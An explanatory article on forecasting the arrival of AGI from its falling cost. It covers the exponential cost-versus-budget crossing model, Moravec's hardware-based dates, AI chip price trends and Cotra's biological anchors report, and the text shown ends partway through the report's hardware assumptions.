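# Modelling the cost of the first AGI project as an exponential decline over time

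## The cost curve and the date at which someone can afford AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do almost any cognitive task as well as a human. Some forecasts of its arrival rely on polls of researchers or extrapolated test scores, while others are based on its cost. Cost-based forecasts assume that the first successful AGI project would be enormously expensive if attempted today, that its cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and that AGI arrives once the cost has fallen to what a company or government can and will pay.

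Several people contributed to this approach. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on falling hardware prices and, as Grace (2015) recounts, later moved the predicted date further into the future. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the suggestion to look for the point where computing prices and a project's budget intersect. The best-known version is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains as a falling cost line that meets a rising line for willingness to spend.

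### AGI, FLOP and dollars

Estimating the cost of AGI requires a definition, and people have meant different things by the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who had in mind systems that match the brain in complexity and speed and can do work that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose ranking AI systems on each against a sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses ten areas but sets the bar at a well-educated adult, and it gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 57%.

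The cost of AGI depends on how it is defined. A system that beats the median adult on all ten faculties would presumably cost less to build than one that beats 99% of adults on all ten. Each definition therefore has its own cost curve, and two forecasters who agree about every trend can still disagree about the date if they define AGI differently.

Most of the money in AI development pays for computation. To train a model, a developer feeds it text, images or practice problems, compares its output with some target, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to shrink the error, repeating this for weeks or months. The unit for counting the work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind a chip performs. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (FLOP/s, which looks similar, is a speed: the number of operations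 a chip performs each second.)

The dollar cost of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) calculates FLOP per dollar by multiplying a chip's peak speed per dollar of purchase price, the share of that peak a real training run achieves (assumed to be 35%), and the time before the owner replaces the chip (two years). In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that price, a hypothetical training run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost $10 trillion. Cheaper or faster chips can reduce the cost by raising the number of FLOP per dollar, and better methods can reduce it by cutting the number of FLOP the task needs.

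### Where the two curves meet

Let C(t) be what the first successful AGI project would cost if someone carried it out t years after the forecast begins. The exponential form of the cost curve is

C(t) = C0·e^(−kt)

where C0 is the starting cost, e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and k is the decline rate. The cost halves every 0.693/k years, 0.693 being the natural logarithm of 2. A k of 0.35 means a halving about every two years.

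The budget curve B(t) is the largest sum that any single project can and will spend at date t. Both verbs matter: a firm that could raise $200 billion but would stake only $20 billion on AGI counts for $20 billion. If budgets grow exponentially at rate g from a starting level B0, then

B(t) = B0·e^(gt)

The crossing date T is the date at which the cost has fallen to the budget. Setting the two expressions equal at T gives

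C0·e^(−kT) = B0·e^(gT)

Dividing both sides by B0 and by e^(−kT) leaves C0/B0 = e^((k+g)T), and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(C0/B0) / (k + g)

The numerator is the gap between cost and budget on a logarithmic scale, and the denominator, k + g, is the rate at which that gap closes. If the budget already covers the cost, there is no wait. If the cost exceeds the budget and k + g is zero or negative, the curves never meet.

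As an invented example, suppose the project would cost $10 trillion today and the largest available budget is $10 billion. The gap is a factor of 1,000, whose natural logarithm is 6.91. If the cost halves every two years, k is 0.347. With a flat budget, T is 6.91/0.347, or about 20 years. If the budget also doubles every two years, the gap closes twice as fast and T is about 10 years. The table adds two variations on the case with a growing budget.

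| Starting cost | Cost halves every | Budget, from $10 billion | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 2 years | flat | 19.9 years |
| $10 trillion | 2 years | doubles every 2 years | 10.0 years |
| $100 trillion | 2 years | doubles every 2 years | 13.3 years |
| $10 trillion | 4 years | doubles every 2 years | 13.3 years |

A starting cost ten times higher adds only 3.3 years. Because the interval depends on the logarithm of the cost, every further factor of ten adds the same 3.3 years, so forecasters can use very rough estimates of C0. Errors in the rates matter more because they stretch or shrink the whole interval. An error that shifts the date by three years over a gap of 1,000 shifts it by six or seven over a gap of a million.

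The date depends only on the sum of k and g, but the amount the winning project pays also depends on their individual values. With the flat budget, it pays $10 billion. With the growing budget, it pays about $316 billion because it buys AGI ten years sooner, when it costs more.

Recent trends are much faster than the ones in the table. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the yearly gains of the past decade at 1.5-fold for computation per dollar, 3-fold for the efficiency of algorithms and 2.5-fold for investment in computing hardware. The first two gains count towards k and the third towards g. Their product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. At a tenfold gain each year, the gap of 1,000 would close in three years. An older essay, *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, does a similar calculation for the decade from 2020 to 2030 and arrives at a combined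 multiplier between 800,000 and 130 million. About half of that growth, measured in powers of ten, comes from bigger budgets.

A forecast of when someone can afford AGI is largely a forecast of investment, which is hard to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts spending on computing and infrastructure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is a yearly rate of about $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so the budget for any one project is smaller. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it would rise from $40 billion to $1 trillion a year in under two and a half years, which would roughly match the whole AI industry's current annual capital spending, by Epoch AI's account. Growth at this rate has to slow soon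 unless the economy changes dramatically.

Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated when the computation for a single training run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP in 2021. Costs had been growing about threefold a year, and extrapolating that rate gave 2032. The study's best guess assumed that growth would slow to about 1.6-fold a year from 2025, which delayed the date by eight years, to 2040. The 90% interval was 2033 to 2062.

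Sandberg's model is an early forecast that carries such uncertainties through to the predicted date. It forecasts whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain, which would be one route to human-level software. In each of 100,000 scenarios, Sandberg drew a random project budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a computing requirement that depended on how finely the brain must be simulated. He then fitted a curve to past data on computing power per dollar and found the year in which the budget could buy the required computing power. Emulation also required brain scanning and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model, and in 43% of scenarios one of these was the last requirement to be met. The median date, given that emulation arrives at all, was 2064.

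That date came from an S-shaped curve, on which computing eventually stops getting cheaper. Writing about an earlier version on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson found it implausible that computing costs would soon hit a permanent floor, and added that a project budget that never grows seems to imply an economy that never grows. When Sandberg removed the floor by fitting a pure exponential, the median moved later, to 2115, rather than earlier as one might expect. The exponential followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster progress after 2000, so the choice of k affected the forecast more than the choice of whether to include a floor.

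### A curve with at most one visible point

Sandberg had decades of data on the price of computing to fit, but nobody has or ever will have such data for the cost of a first AGI project. The cost curve is counterfactual. C(5) is what the project would cost if someone carried it out five years from now, and if nobody does, that figure stays unknown. When a project succeeds, it supplies the only point on the curve that can ever be observed, because no later project can be the first.

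Even the one point on the curve will be imprecise. A project that succeeds after spending $300 billion might have succeeded with $100 billion. If a project fails after spending $50 billion, that is weak evidence that the true cost was higher, since its leaders may have chosen the wrong method. The start of the curve is also hypothetical. Any finite C0 implies that AGI could already be built for some amount of money. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* quotes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who holds this view outright.

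One point on the cost curve doesn't determine its slope, so a forecaster has to take k from something else that has been getting cheaper. The best general evidence on such declines comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), *How predictable is technological progress?*, who studied the costs of 53 technologies. Their basic formula, p_t = p_0·e^(μt), is the same cost curve in different notation, with μ negative when a technology gets cheaper. They made forecasts from past dates using only the data available by then, and compared them with what happened. Trends were consistent enough for useful forecasts, though the errors grew the further ahead they looked. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady drift plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate, so even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would be less certain about each later year.

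The drift varies enormously between technologies. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive over the period plotted. Solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in constant dollars, and since 1980 the decline has averaged about 10% a year. In the illustration above, if cost falls at solar's 10% a year, a budget that doubles every two years reaches it after about 15 years, and a flat budget after about 66. At coal's rate, the growing budget takes 20 years and the flat budget never reaches the cost.

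Farmer and Lafond's records were short, often only 15 or 20 data points, so they pooled data across technologies to estimate how large forecast errors tend to be. But they still estimated each technology's drift from its own history. The first AGI project has no such history, so a forecaster needs an argument from outside the pooled statistics that the project resembles, say, computer chips more than nuclear plants.

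### Achieving, reproducing and running

Much confusion about falling AI costs comes from using "cost" for different sums of money. Here, C(t) is the cost of being the first to achieve AGI, including experiments, abandoned approaches and salaries as well as the training run that succeeds.

Published figures usually cover far less. Epoch AI's estimates of a model's training compute, for example, count the final run and leave out the experiments before it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final training runs of the models it released. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the spending included trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data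 and models that the companies never released. Some of that work served other products or later models, so not all of it counts toward the cost of a single result. Still, a forecaster who uses the price of a final run as C0 could easily be too low by a factor of five or ten. In the illustration with a growing budget, an error of that size makes the crossing two or three years too early.

A company reproducing an AGI that someone else has built knows that the goal is reachable and may know roughly how to reach it. Denain and Wu reason that such a competitor could get there for a fraction of the original cost. The saving has limits. Epoch AI points out that companies like MiniMax still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. The saving is also available only after someone has paid for the first AGI, so it cannot make the first AGI arrive sooner.

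The running cost is the cost of operating an AGI once it exists. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) tabulates this cost under different assumptions. If a dollar buys ten times as much computation as in 2023, a human-equivalent system that needs 10^17 FLOP/s costs about $30 an hour, and one that needs 10^20 FLOP/s costs about $30,000 an hour. Almost nobody would pay the higher price, so a project could achieve AGI years before AGI was cheap enough to do ordinary work. Sandberg's model uses the running cost, since it compares the budget with the cost of a computer able to run one emulation in real time.

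The steepest declines are also in running costs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold decline, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This estimate covers jobs that AI systems can already do, so it doesn't measure how quickly the cost of doing something for the first time falls. Using it as k would move the crossing in the illustration with a growing budget from 10 years to 4, without any new evidence about that first-time cost.

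### What the exponential form takes for granted

Anyone who writes the cost as C0·e^(−kt) and waits for a budget to reach it makes five assumptions.

- The starting cost is known, at least to within a few factors of ten, for a project that nobody yet knows how to carry out.
- The rate k is constant, so progress in chips and methods never speeds up for long or runs into a limit.
- Time itself lowers the cost, at the same pace whether the world spends heavily on AI research and chip factories or stops spending altogether.
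- Each project inherits what earlier projects learned, even when the earlier projects belonged to rivals who kept their results secret.
- Money is the only constraint, which was plainly untrue of the atomic bomb: Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, judge that the United States could have devoted 40% of its GDP to military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature for anyone to know what to spend the money on.

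## Hardware prices as the model for the decline

In 1974 Hans Moravec charted the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and a cent in 1970. A hundredfold fall each decade is equivalent to halving every 18 months. Moravec used this chart and several later ones to estimate when human-level AI would become affordable. His *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how those estimates changed. Later cost-based forecasts also take at least part of their decline rate from computer hardware.

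### Transistors per chip and computation per dollar

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. It concerns how much fits on a chip, whatever the chip costs. A cost curve needs price-performance, the computation that one dollar buys. A simple identity connects the two:

FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per dollar × FLOP/s per transistor

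Packing more transistors onto a chip increases transistors per dollar only if the chip's price rises more slowly than the transistor count. FLOP/s per transistor depends on the chip's design. Engineers can raise it by devoting more of the chip to matrix multiplications, which dominate AI computation, or by letting the chip work with shorter numbers. AI chips represent a number with 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits (binary digits), and halving the length usually doubles the speed but loses some precision.

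*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of changes in chip speed and price. It used data on 102 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. From 2007 to 2025, speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose by 62.3% a year, but launch prices also rose by 14.8% a year, so computation per dollar grew by only 40.8% a year. That is almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, but this is a coincidence, because chip speed grew faster than Moore's law would suggest and higher prices cancelled the difference.

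### From the retina to a date

Moravec needed to know how much computing power human-level intelligence takes, and he started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasons that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

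100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the shakiest step. For his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10^13 operations per second. His essay *The Universal Robot* equates that with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in the 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10^12. The choice of scaling method can therefore change the answer a hundredfold, even if the estimate for the retina stays the same.

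Moravec checks his estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS, against its memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, roughly the ratio computers have had throughout their history. The agreement is weak evidence for his estimate, since computers have that ratio because customers like it, and brains need not share it.

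Moravec turned the requirement into a date by extending the historical fall in computing prices until the required power cost what he thought someone would pay. That amount is a budget, though he didn't call it one, and it changed far more than his estimate for the brain did.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
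| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | by 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 | about 2030 |

In 1974 Moravec imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme that would wire a million microprocessors together. By the end of the decade it was clear that no such project was coming. By 1998, supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could do a few million MIPS, not very far from his target, but he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single human when real humans were plentiful and cheap. Between the first row of the table and the last, the requirement rose by a factor of 100 and the budget fell by a factor of a few million. Measured in powers of ten, the smaller budget accounts for about three-quarters of the added distance, though budgets have risen since then.

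In *Rise of the Robots*, written for Scientific American around 2008, Moravec keeps the figure of 100 million MIPS. He estimates that home computers will need another 20 or 30 years to reach that speed and predicts a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

As forecasts of hardware, these have done very well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, so the supercomputer that Moravec had expected before 2010 came early and under budget. The $1,000 machine is close as well. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) puts the 2025 price of Nvidia's B200 chip at $18 per trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that price, 10^14 operations per second cost about $1,800. With prices falling 30% a year, the study's estimate, they would cost less than $1,000 in 2027. (This covers the chip alone, and a 16-bit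 operation isn't quite the same thing as one of Moravec's instructions.)

But human-level AI did not arrive in 2004 or 2010. One reason is that Moravec estimated the speed needed to run a mind, and a project must first create one. He recognized the difference in the 1998 chapter, where he imagines factories training robot software on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot. His dates leave out that factor, which would add 20 years to them if prices halve every two years.

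The other reason is that computing power may not be enough. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argues that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines. Robin Hanson questioned this in an exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire all the rest? Hanson meant this to sound absurd. AI companies have since done part of it by spending more on computation than on people, but they have kept their researchers.

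### A falling price for an AI that already exists

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of extrapolation but gave separate dates for hardware and software. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020, and researchers to have largely mastered the software by 2029. Hardware price trends can support the 2020 date, but the nine-year gap is a guess about how fast researchers would learn to write the software.

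In the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall quotes Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates and adds his own projection. He writes that an AI that costs a million dollars in 2020 will cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, give or take a decade. This is an exponential decline in which the cost halves every year. Hall calls that the rate of Moore's law, but it is twice as fast. At the Moore's law rate of a halving every two years, the million-dollar AI would still cost almost $1,000 in 2040.

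Hall's curve begins with the condition "If you have a human-level AI", so it doesn't forecast when AGI will become affordable. The million dollars is the price of one more copy of a machine that somebody already knows how to build. The curve after 2020 would look the same whether the first project had cost a billion dollars or a trillion. Extending the curve backwards would put the price of an AGI at $1 billion in 2010. Plenty of companies and governments could have raised that sum, but nobody knew how to build an AGI with it.

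Hall didn't think hardware was the main obstacle. He guessed that human-level thought needs between 10 and 100 trillion operations per second. GPUs then cost about $2,500 per trillion operations per second, so by his estimate a computer as powerful as a brain already cost between $25,000 and $250,000. He asked whether AI would come gradually as computing got cheaper, or suddenly, when someone found the missing idea after hardware was already cheap. If it came suddenly, hardware prices would be almost no help in predicting the date.

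### How fast AI chips are getting cheaper

The most recent measurement comes from Epoch AI, which in August 2026 estimated the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49% as the current rate.

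The table sets this beside other measurements. An older Epoch AI study covers GPUs in general and those used for machine learning.

| Source | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older study | speed, all GPUs | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, older study | speed, machine-learning GPUs | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit speed, Nvidia | 31% | 2.5 years |
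| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit speed, Nvidia | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | memory capacity, Nvidia | 9% | 8.0 years |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 16-bit speed | 43% | 1.9 years |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | speed at each chip's shortest number format | 69% | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | speed × number length, chips actually sold | 49% | 1.7 years |

The studies' estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a study that counts the gains from every new number format finds the fastest progress. Epoch AI multiplies speed by the length of the numbers, which largely removes that effect.

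If a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, a fixed amount of computation costs 33% less each year, and k is the natural logarithm of 1.49, or 0.40. With a flat budget, a thousandfold gap between cost and budget would close in about 17 years. The ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval give 14 and 22 years.

The growth was also uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year, and at that rate closing the same gap would take almost 120 years. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year. Twelve quarters of data with one such jump are weak evidence for a rate projected over decades, though the longer records give similar figures.

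The price also depends on who is buying. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so it could cut prices to a quarter of their current level and still cover its production costs. Google designs its own chips and pays its manufacturing partners much less. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. A Google project therefore has a different cost curve from a project that buys from Nvidia. More competition could cause a sharp one-time drop in prices without any technical progress.

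### The case that progress is slowing

Pessimists point to the cost of making transistors. Chipmakers print chips on silicon discs called wafers, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, reports that a wafer from TSMC's newest process costs about 66% more than one from the previous generation, so it must carry about 66% more working transistors to keep the cost per transistor level. Sims also cites an analysis suggesting that the cost per transistor hasn't fallen in more than a decade. TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* adds that wafer prices doubled between 2014 and 2016.

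If that analysis is right, nearly all the recent gains came from getting more computation out of each transistor. Some of those gains are hard to repeat. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and circuits specialised for matrix multiplication in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Number formats have already shrunk to 4 bits and can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that this source of progress can continue. According to TechSpot, the heads of the chipmakers AMD and Intel accept that Moore's law has slowed but expect further gains from techniques such as stacking chips.

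None of this has shown up yet in performance per dollar, which was 91% higher for chips bought in 2025 than for those bought in 2024. A forecaster could reasonably use a rate of about 40% or 50% a year for the next few years. Using that rate for the next 20 years assumes a steady supply of new design tricks, and there is no trend line for those.

Memory is a more immediate problem. An AI chip needs fast memory beside it to hold the model and supply the processor with data, and in Nvidia's chips the memory capacity per dollar has grown by only 9% a year. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. In 2026 demand exceeded supply. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that carmakers, retailers and medical device makers were among the industries that asked the US government for help in June. In August, Fortune's *Nvidia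 customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reported that many servers with Nvidia chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that rental prices for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had risen by 40%. Epoch AI's price data end in 2025, so the 49% includes none of these increases.

A single price rise has little effect on a long-range forecast. If computation per dollar grows by 49% a year, a 15% price increase delays the decline by about four months, and a 40% increase by about ten. A shortage that lasted for years would matter more because it would lower the rate of decline. If memory were the main expense of an AGI project and memory per dollar grew only at the historical 9% a year, a tenfold fall in cost would take 27 years instead of six.

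### What a hardware chart leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI safety, argues that even a perfectly known curve for hardware prices wouldn't give a date for AGI. He made this argument in 2021, during a dispute about the biological anchors report, in an imaginary conversation with the Moravec of 1988. In his account, the timing of AGI depends on the computing power available, the state of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and a function that gives the computing power needed at each level of knowledge. Only computing power has a graph that anyone can extend. Knowledge is much harder to measure, and he writes that "we know almost nothing" about the function.

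In terms of the cost curve, the argument looks like this:

C(t) = p(t) · F(K(t))

Here p(t) is the price of one FLOP, K(t) is what researchers know at date t, and F(K) is the number of FLOP a project needs with that knowledge. Hardware data give p(t), so a forecaster who takes k from hardware alone assumes that F(K(t)) stays constant. Moravec in effect set that constant with his estimate of the brain's computing power.

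Yudkowsky doubts that the brain is a good guide to how much computation AGI needs, because he expects that someone who really understood intelligence could match a human with fewer operations than the brain performs. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do in sequence, perhaps in far fewer steps. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. This is weaker evidence, because a brain that wastes energy doesn't necessarily waste operations. But builders who understand little about intelligence could also need far more computation than the brain performs, and Moravec's method provides no estimate of how much more.

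The conversation is a little unfair to Moravec. Its fictional version of him predicts strong AI around 2010, while his book tied that date to a $10 million computer and gave 2030 for a $1,000 one. The argument applies just as well to 2030 or 2040, though.

Someone who knows how fast a danger is growing, but not its current level, can say that the situation is getting worse but not when it will become an emergency. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a half-joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", according to which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose this were exactly true, and that the world is in danger once the minimum reaches 130. The danger is 90 years away if the minimum is 190 today, but only 15 years away if it is 140.

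### When a wrong starting level does little harm

Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec replies that even if two of the estimates are each wrong by a factor of ten, in the same direction, the date moves by only about seven years. The arithmetic is right if computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec believed it did in the 1990s. If it grows by 49% a year, the same errors move the date by 11 to 12 years.

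Moravec's revisions illustrate the reply. Between his 1988 book and the late 1990s, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. His date for a $1,000 machine that matched the brain stayed at about 2030, because computing prices had started to fall faster.

The joke about mad science and the model of AGI's cost have the same mathematical structure, since an exponential decline is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They differ in how many years of decline the uncertainty about the starting level is equivalent to. The table shows how many years too early a forecast is if the true cost is higher than assumed and the budget is flat.

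| Growth in what a dollar buys | Cost 10 times too low | 1,000 times too low | 1 million times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year (Moravec's 1990s) | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 49% a year (AI chips since 2023) | 6 years | 17 years | 35 years |
| 9% a year (memory capacity) | 27 years | 80 years | 160 years |

The reply therefore works if the decline is fast and the estimate is within a few powers of ten. The hundredfold spread in Moravec's possible brain estimates would be tolerable, but a millionfold error would be too large if only hardware prices were changing. Better algorithms and growing budgets make the reply stronger. At the combined tenfold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues report, even a millionfold error means a delay of only six years, if that pace lasts.

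The model also depends on cheaper computation eventually being enough to build AGI. Virginia Tech's 2004 computer met Moravec's 1988 requirement for less than his $10 million, without producing AGI. A defender could answer that the requirement was 1,000 times too low and, with prices halving every two years, move the date to 2024. If that date also passed without AGI, another factor of 1,000 would move it to 2044. Each revision is reasonable on its own, but the hardware data can't show whether a project needs more computation or is missing an idea.

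## A full cost model and how it fared: the biological anchors report

A hardware chart shows the price of a FLOP, but not how many FLOP a project needs or how quickly better methods reduce that number. The biological anchors report is the most developed attempt to estimate all of these and the budget together. Its author is Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she worked on the report from about May 2019 to July 2020. OpenAI released GPT-2 shortly before she started and GPT-3 shortly before she finished.

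*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts transformative AI (TAI) rather than AGI. TAI is AI with a very large effect on the economy, and Cotra has in mind a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. An AGI that stayed too expensive for ordinary work might not qualify as TAI.

### From required FLOP to a probability

The model compares the cost of training a transformative system in year t with the most that anyone will spend on one training run:

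cost(t) = required FLOP(t) / FLOP per dollar(t)

Suppose better algorithms halve the required FLOP every a years, and the price of a FLOP halves every p years. Then

cost(t) = (R/D) · 2^(−t/a − t/p)

where R is the number of FLOP needed with the methods of 2020 and D is the number that a dollar bought in 2020. This is the exponential cost curve again, with R/D as the starting cost and k = 0.693 × (1/a + 1/p). With a at 2.6 years and p at 2.5, both close to the report's values, the cost halves about every 15 months.

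Cotra gave R a probability distribution rather than a single value, so the model produces a probability for each year, equal to the share of the distribution that a project could afford by then. This is only the probability that the computation is affordable. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, the model treats computation as the key bottleneck, so it assumes that data, engineers and ideas will be available by the time a project can afford the computation.

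### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra put most of her work into estimating R. She considered six hypotheses about how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, each with its own distribution, and assigned a probability to each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 5% |
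| Short horizon | a roughly brain-sized neural network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
| Genome | a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | the same network, with hours or days at a time | 30% |
| Long horizon | the same network, with months or years at a time | 15% |
| Evolution | the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
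| None of these | more than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

The lifetime estimate assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP over 32 years, or roughly 10^9 seconds. At the 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that much computation would cost $10 million. Cotra set the median 1,000 times higher, partly because AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a human about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

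For evolution, she multiplied about 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at any time and 10^4 FLOP per animal per second to get 10^41 FLOP. The animal figures are for nematodes, which are tiny worms, because most of our ancestors had very small nervous systems. Buying that much computation in 2020 would have cost $10^24, or roughly ten billion years of world economic output.

The three neural-network hypotheses carry 65% of the weight between them. They use the formula

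training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs for each second of human-speed experience. Cotra's central estimate is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), with a central estimate of 3 × 10^14. K·P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with model size (α is about 0.8). H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped.

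Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that handles customer service calls gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes. A model that learns how to acquire new skills might need months of experience before anyone could tell whether it had improved. She considered values from one second to several years plausible. A year contains about 32 million seconds, so H alone can change the compute estimate by more than seven powers of ten. Her medians therefore range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

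She then set the probability of any requirement below about 10^23 FLOP to zero, because AlphaStar had already used that much without transforming the economy. She also reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP, reasoning that some rich company would probably have tried a run of that size if it looked likely to work. These changes cut about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

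The combined distribution still covers more than 20 powers of ten, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. The weights are personal judgements, as Cotra acknowledges. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less computation would suffice, but thought someone could defend a one-third chance.

### Three trends that close the gap

For hardware, the report assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 32% more each year. This rate is close to the older measurements for GPUs and well below the 49% that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra chose this rate because progress had slowed recently but the older, faster trend had lasted much longer, and because she expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips specialised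 for deep learning. She considered the forecast reasonable until about 2040 and "murky" after that.

Her starting price was soon out of date. If a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and the price halved every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. In 2022 she raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18 because a new Nvidia chip offered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the one she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections raised the figure almost tenfold, without any change in the rate at which the price falls.

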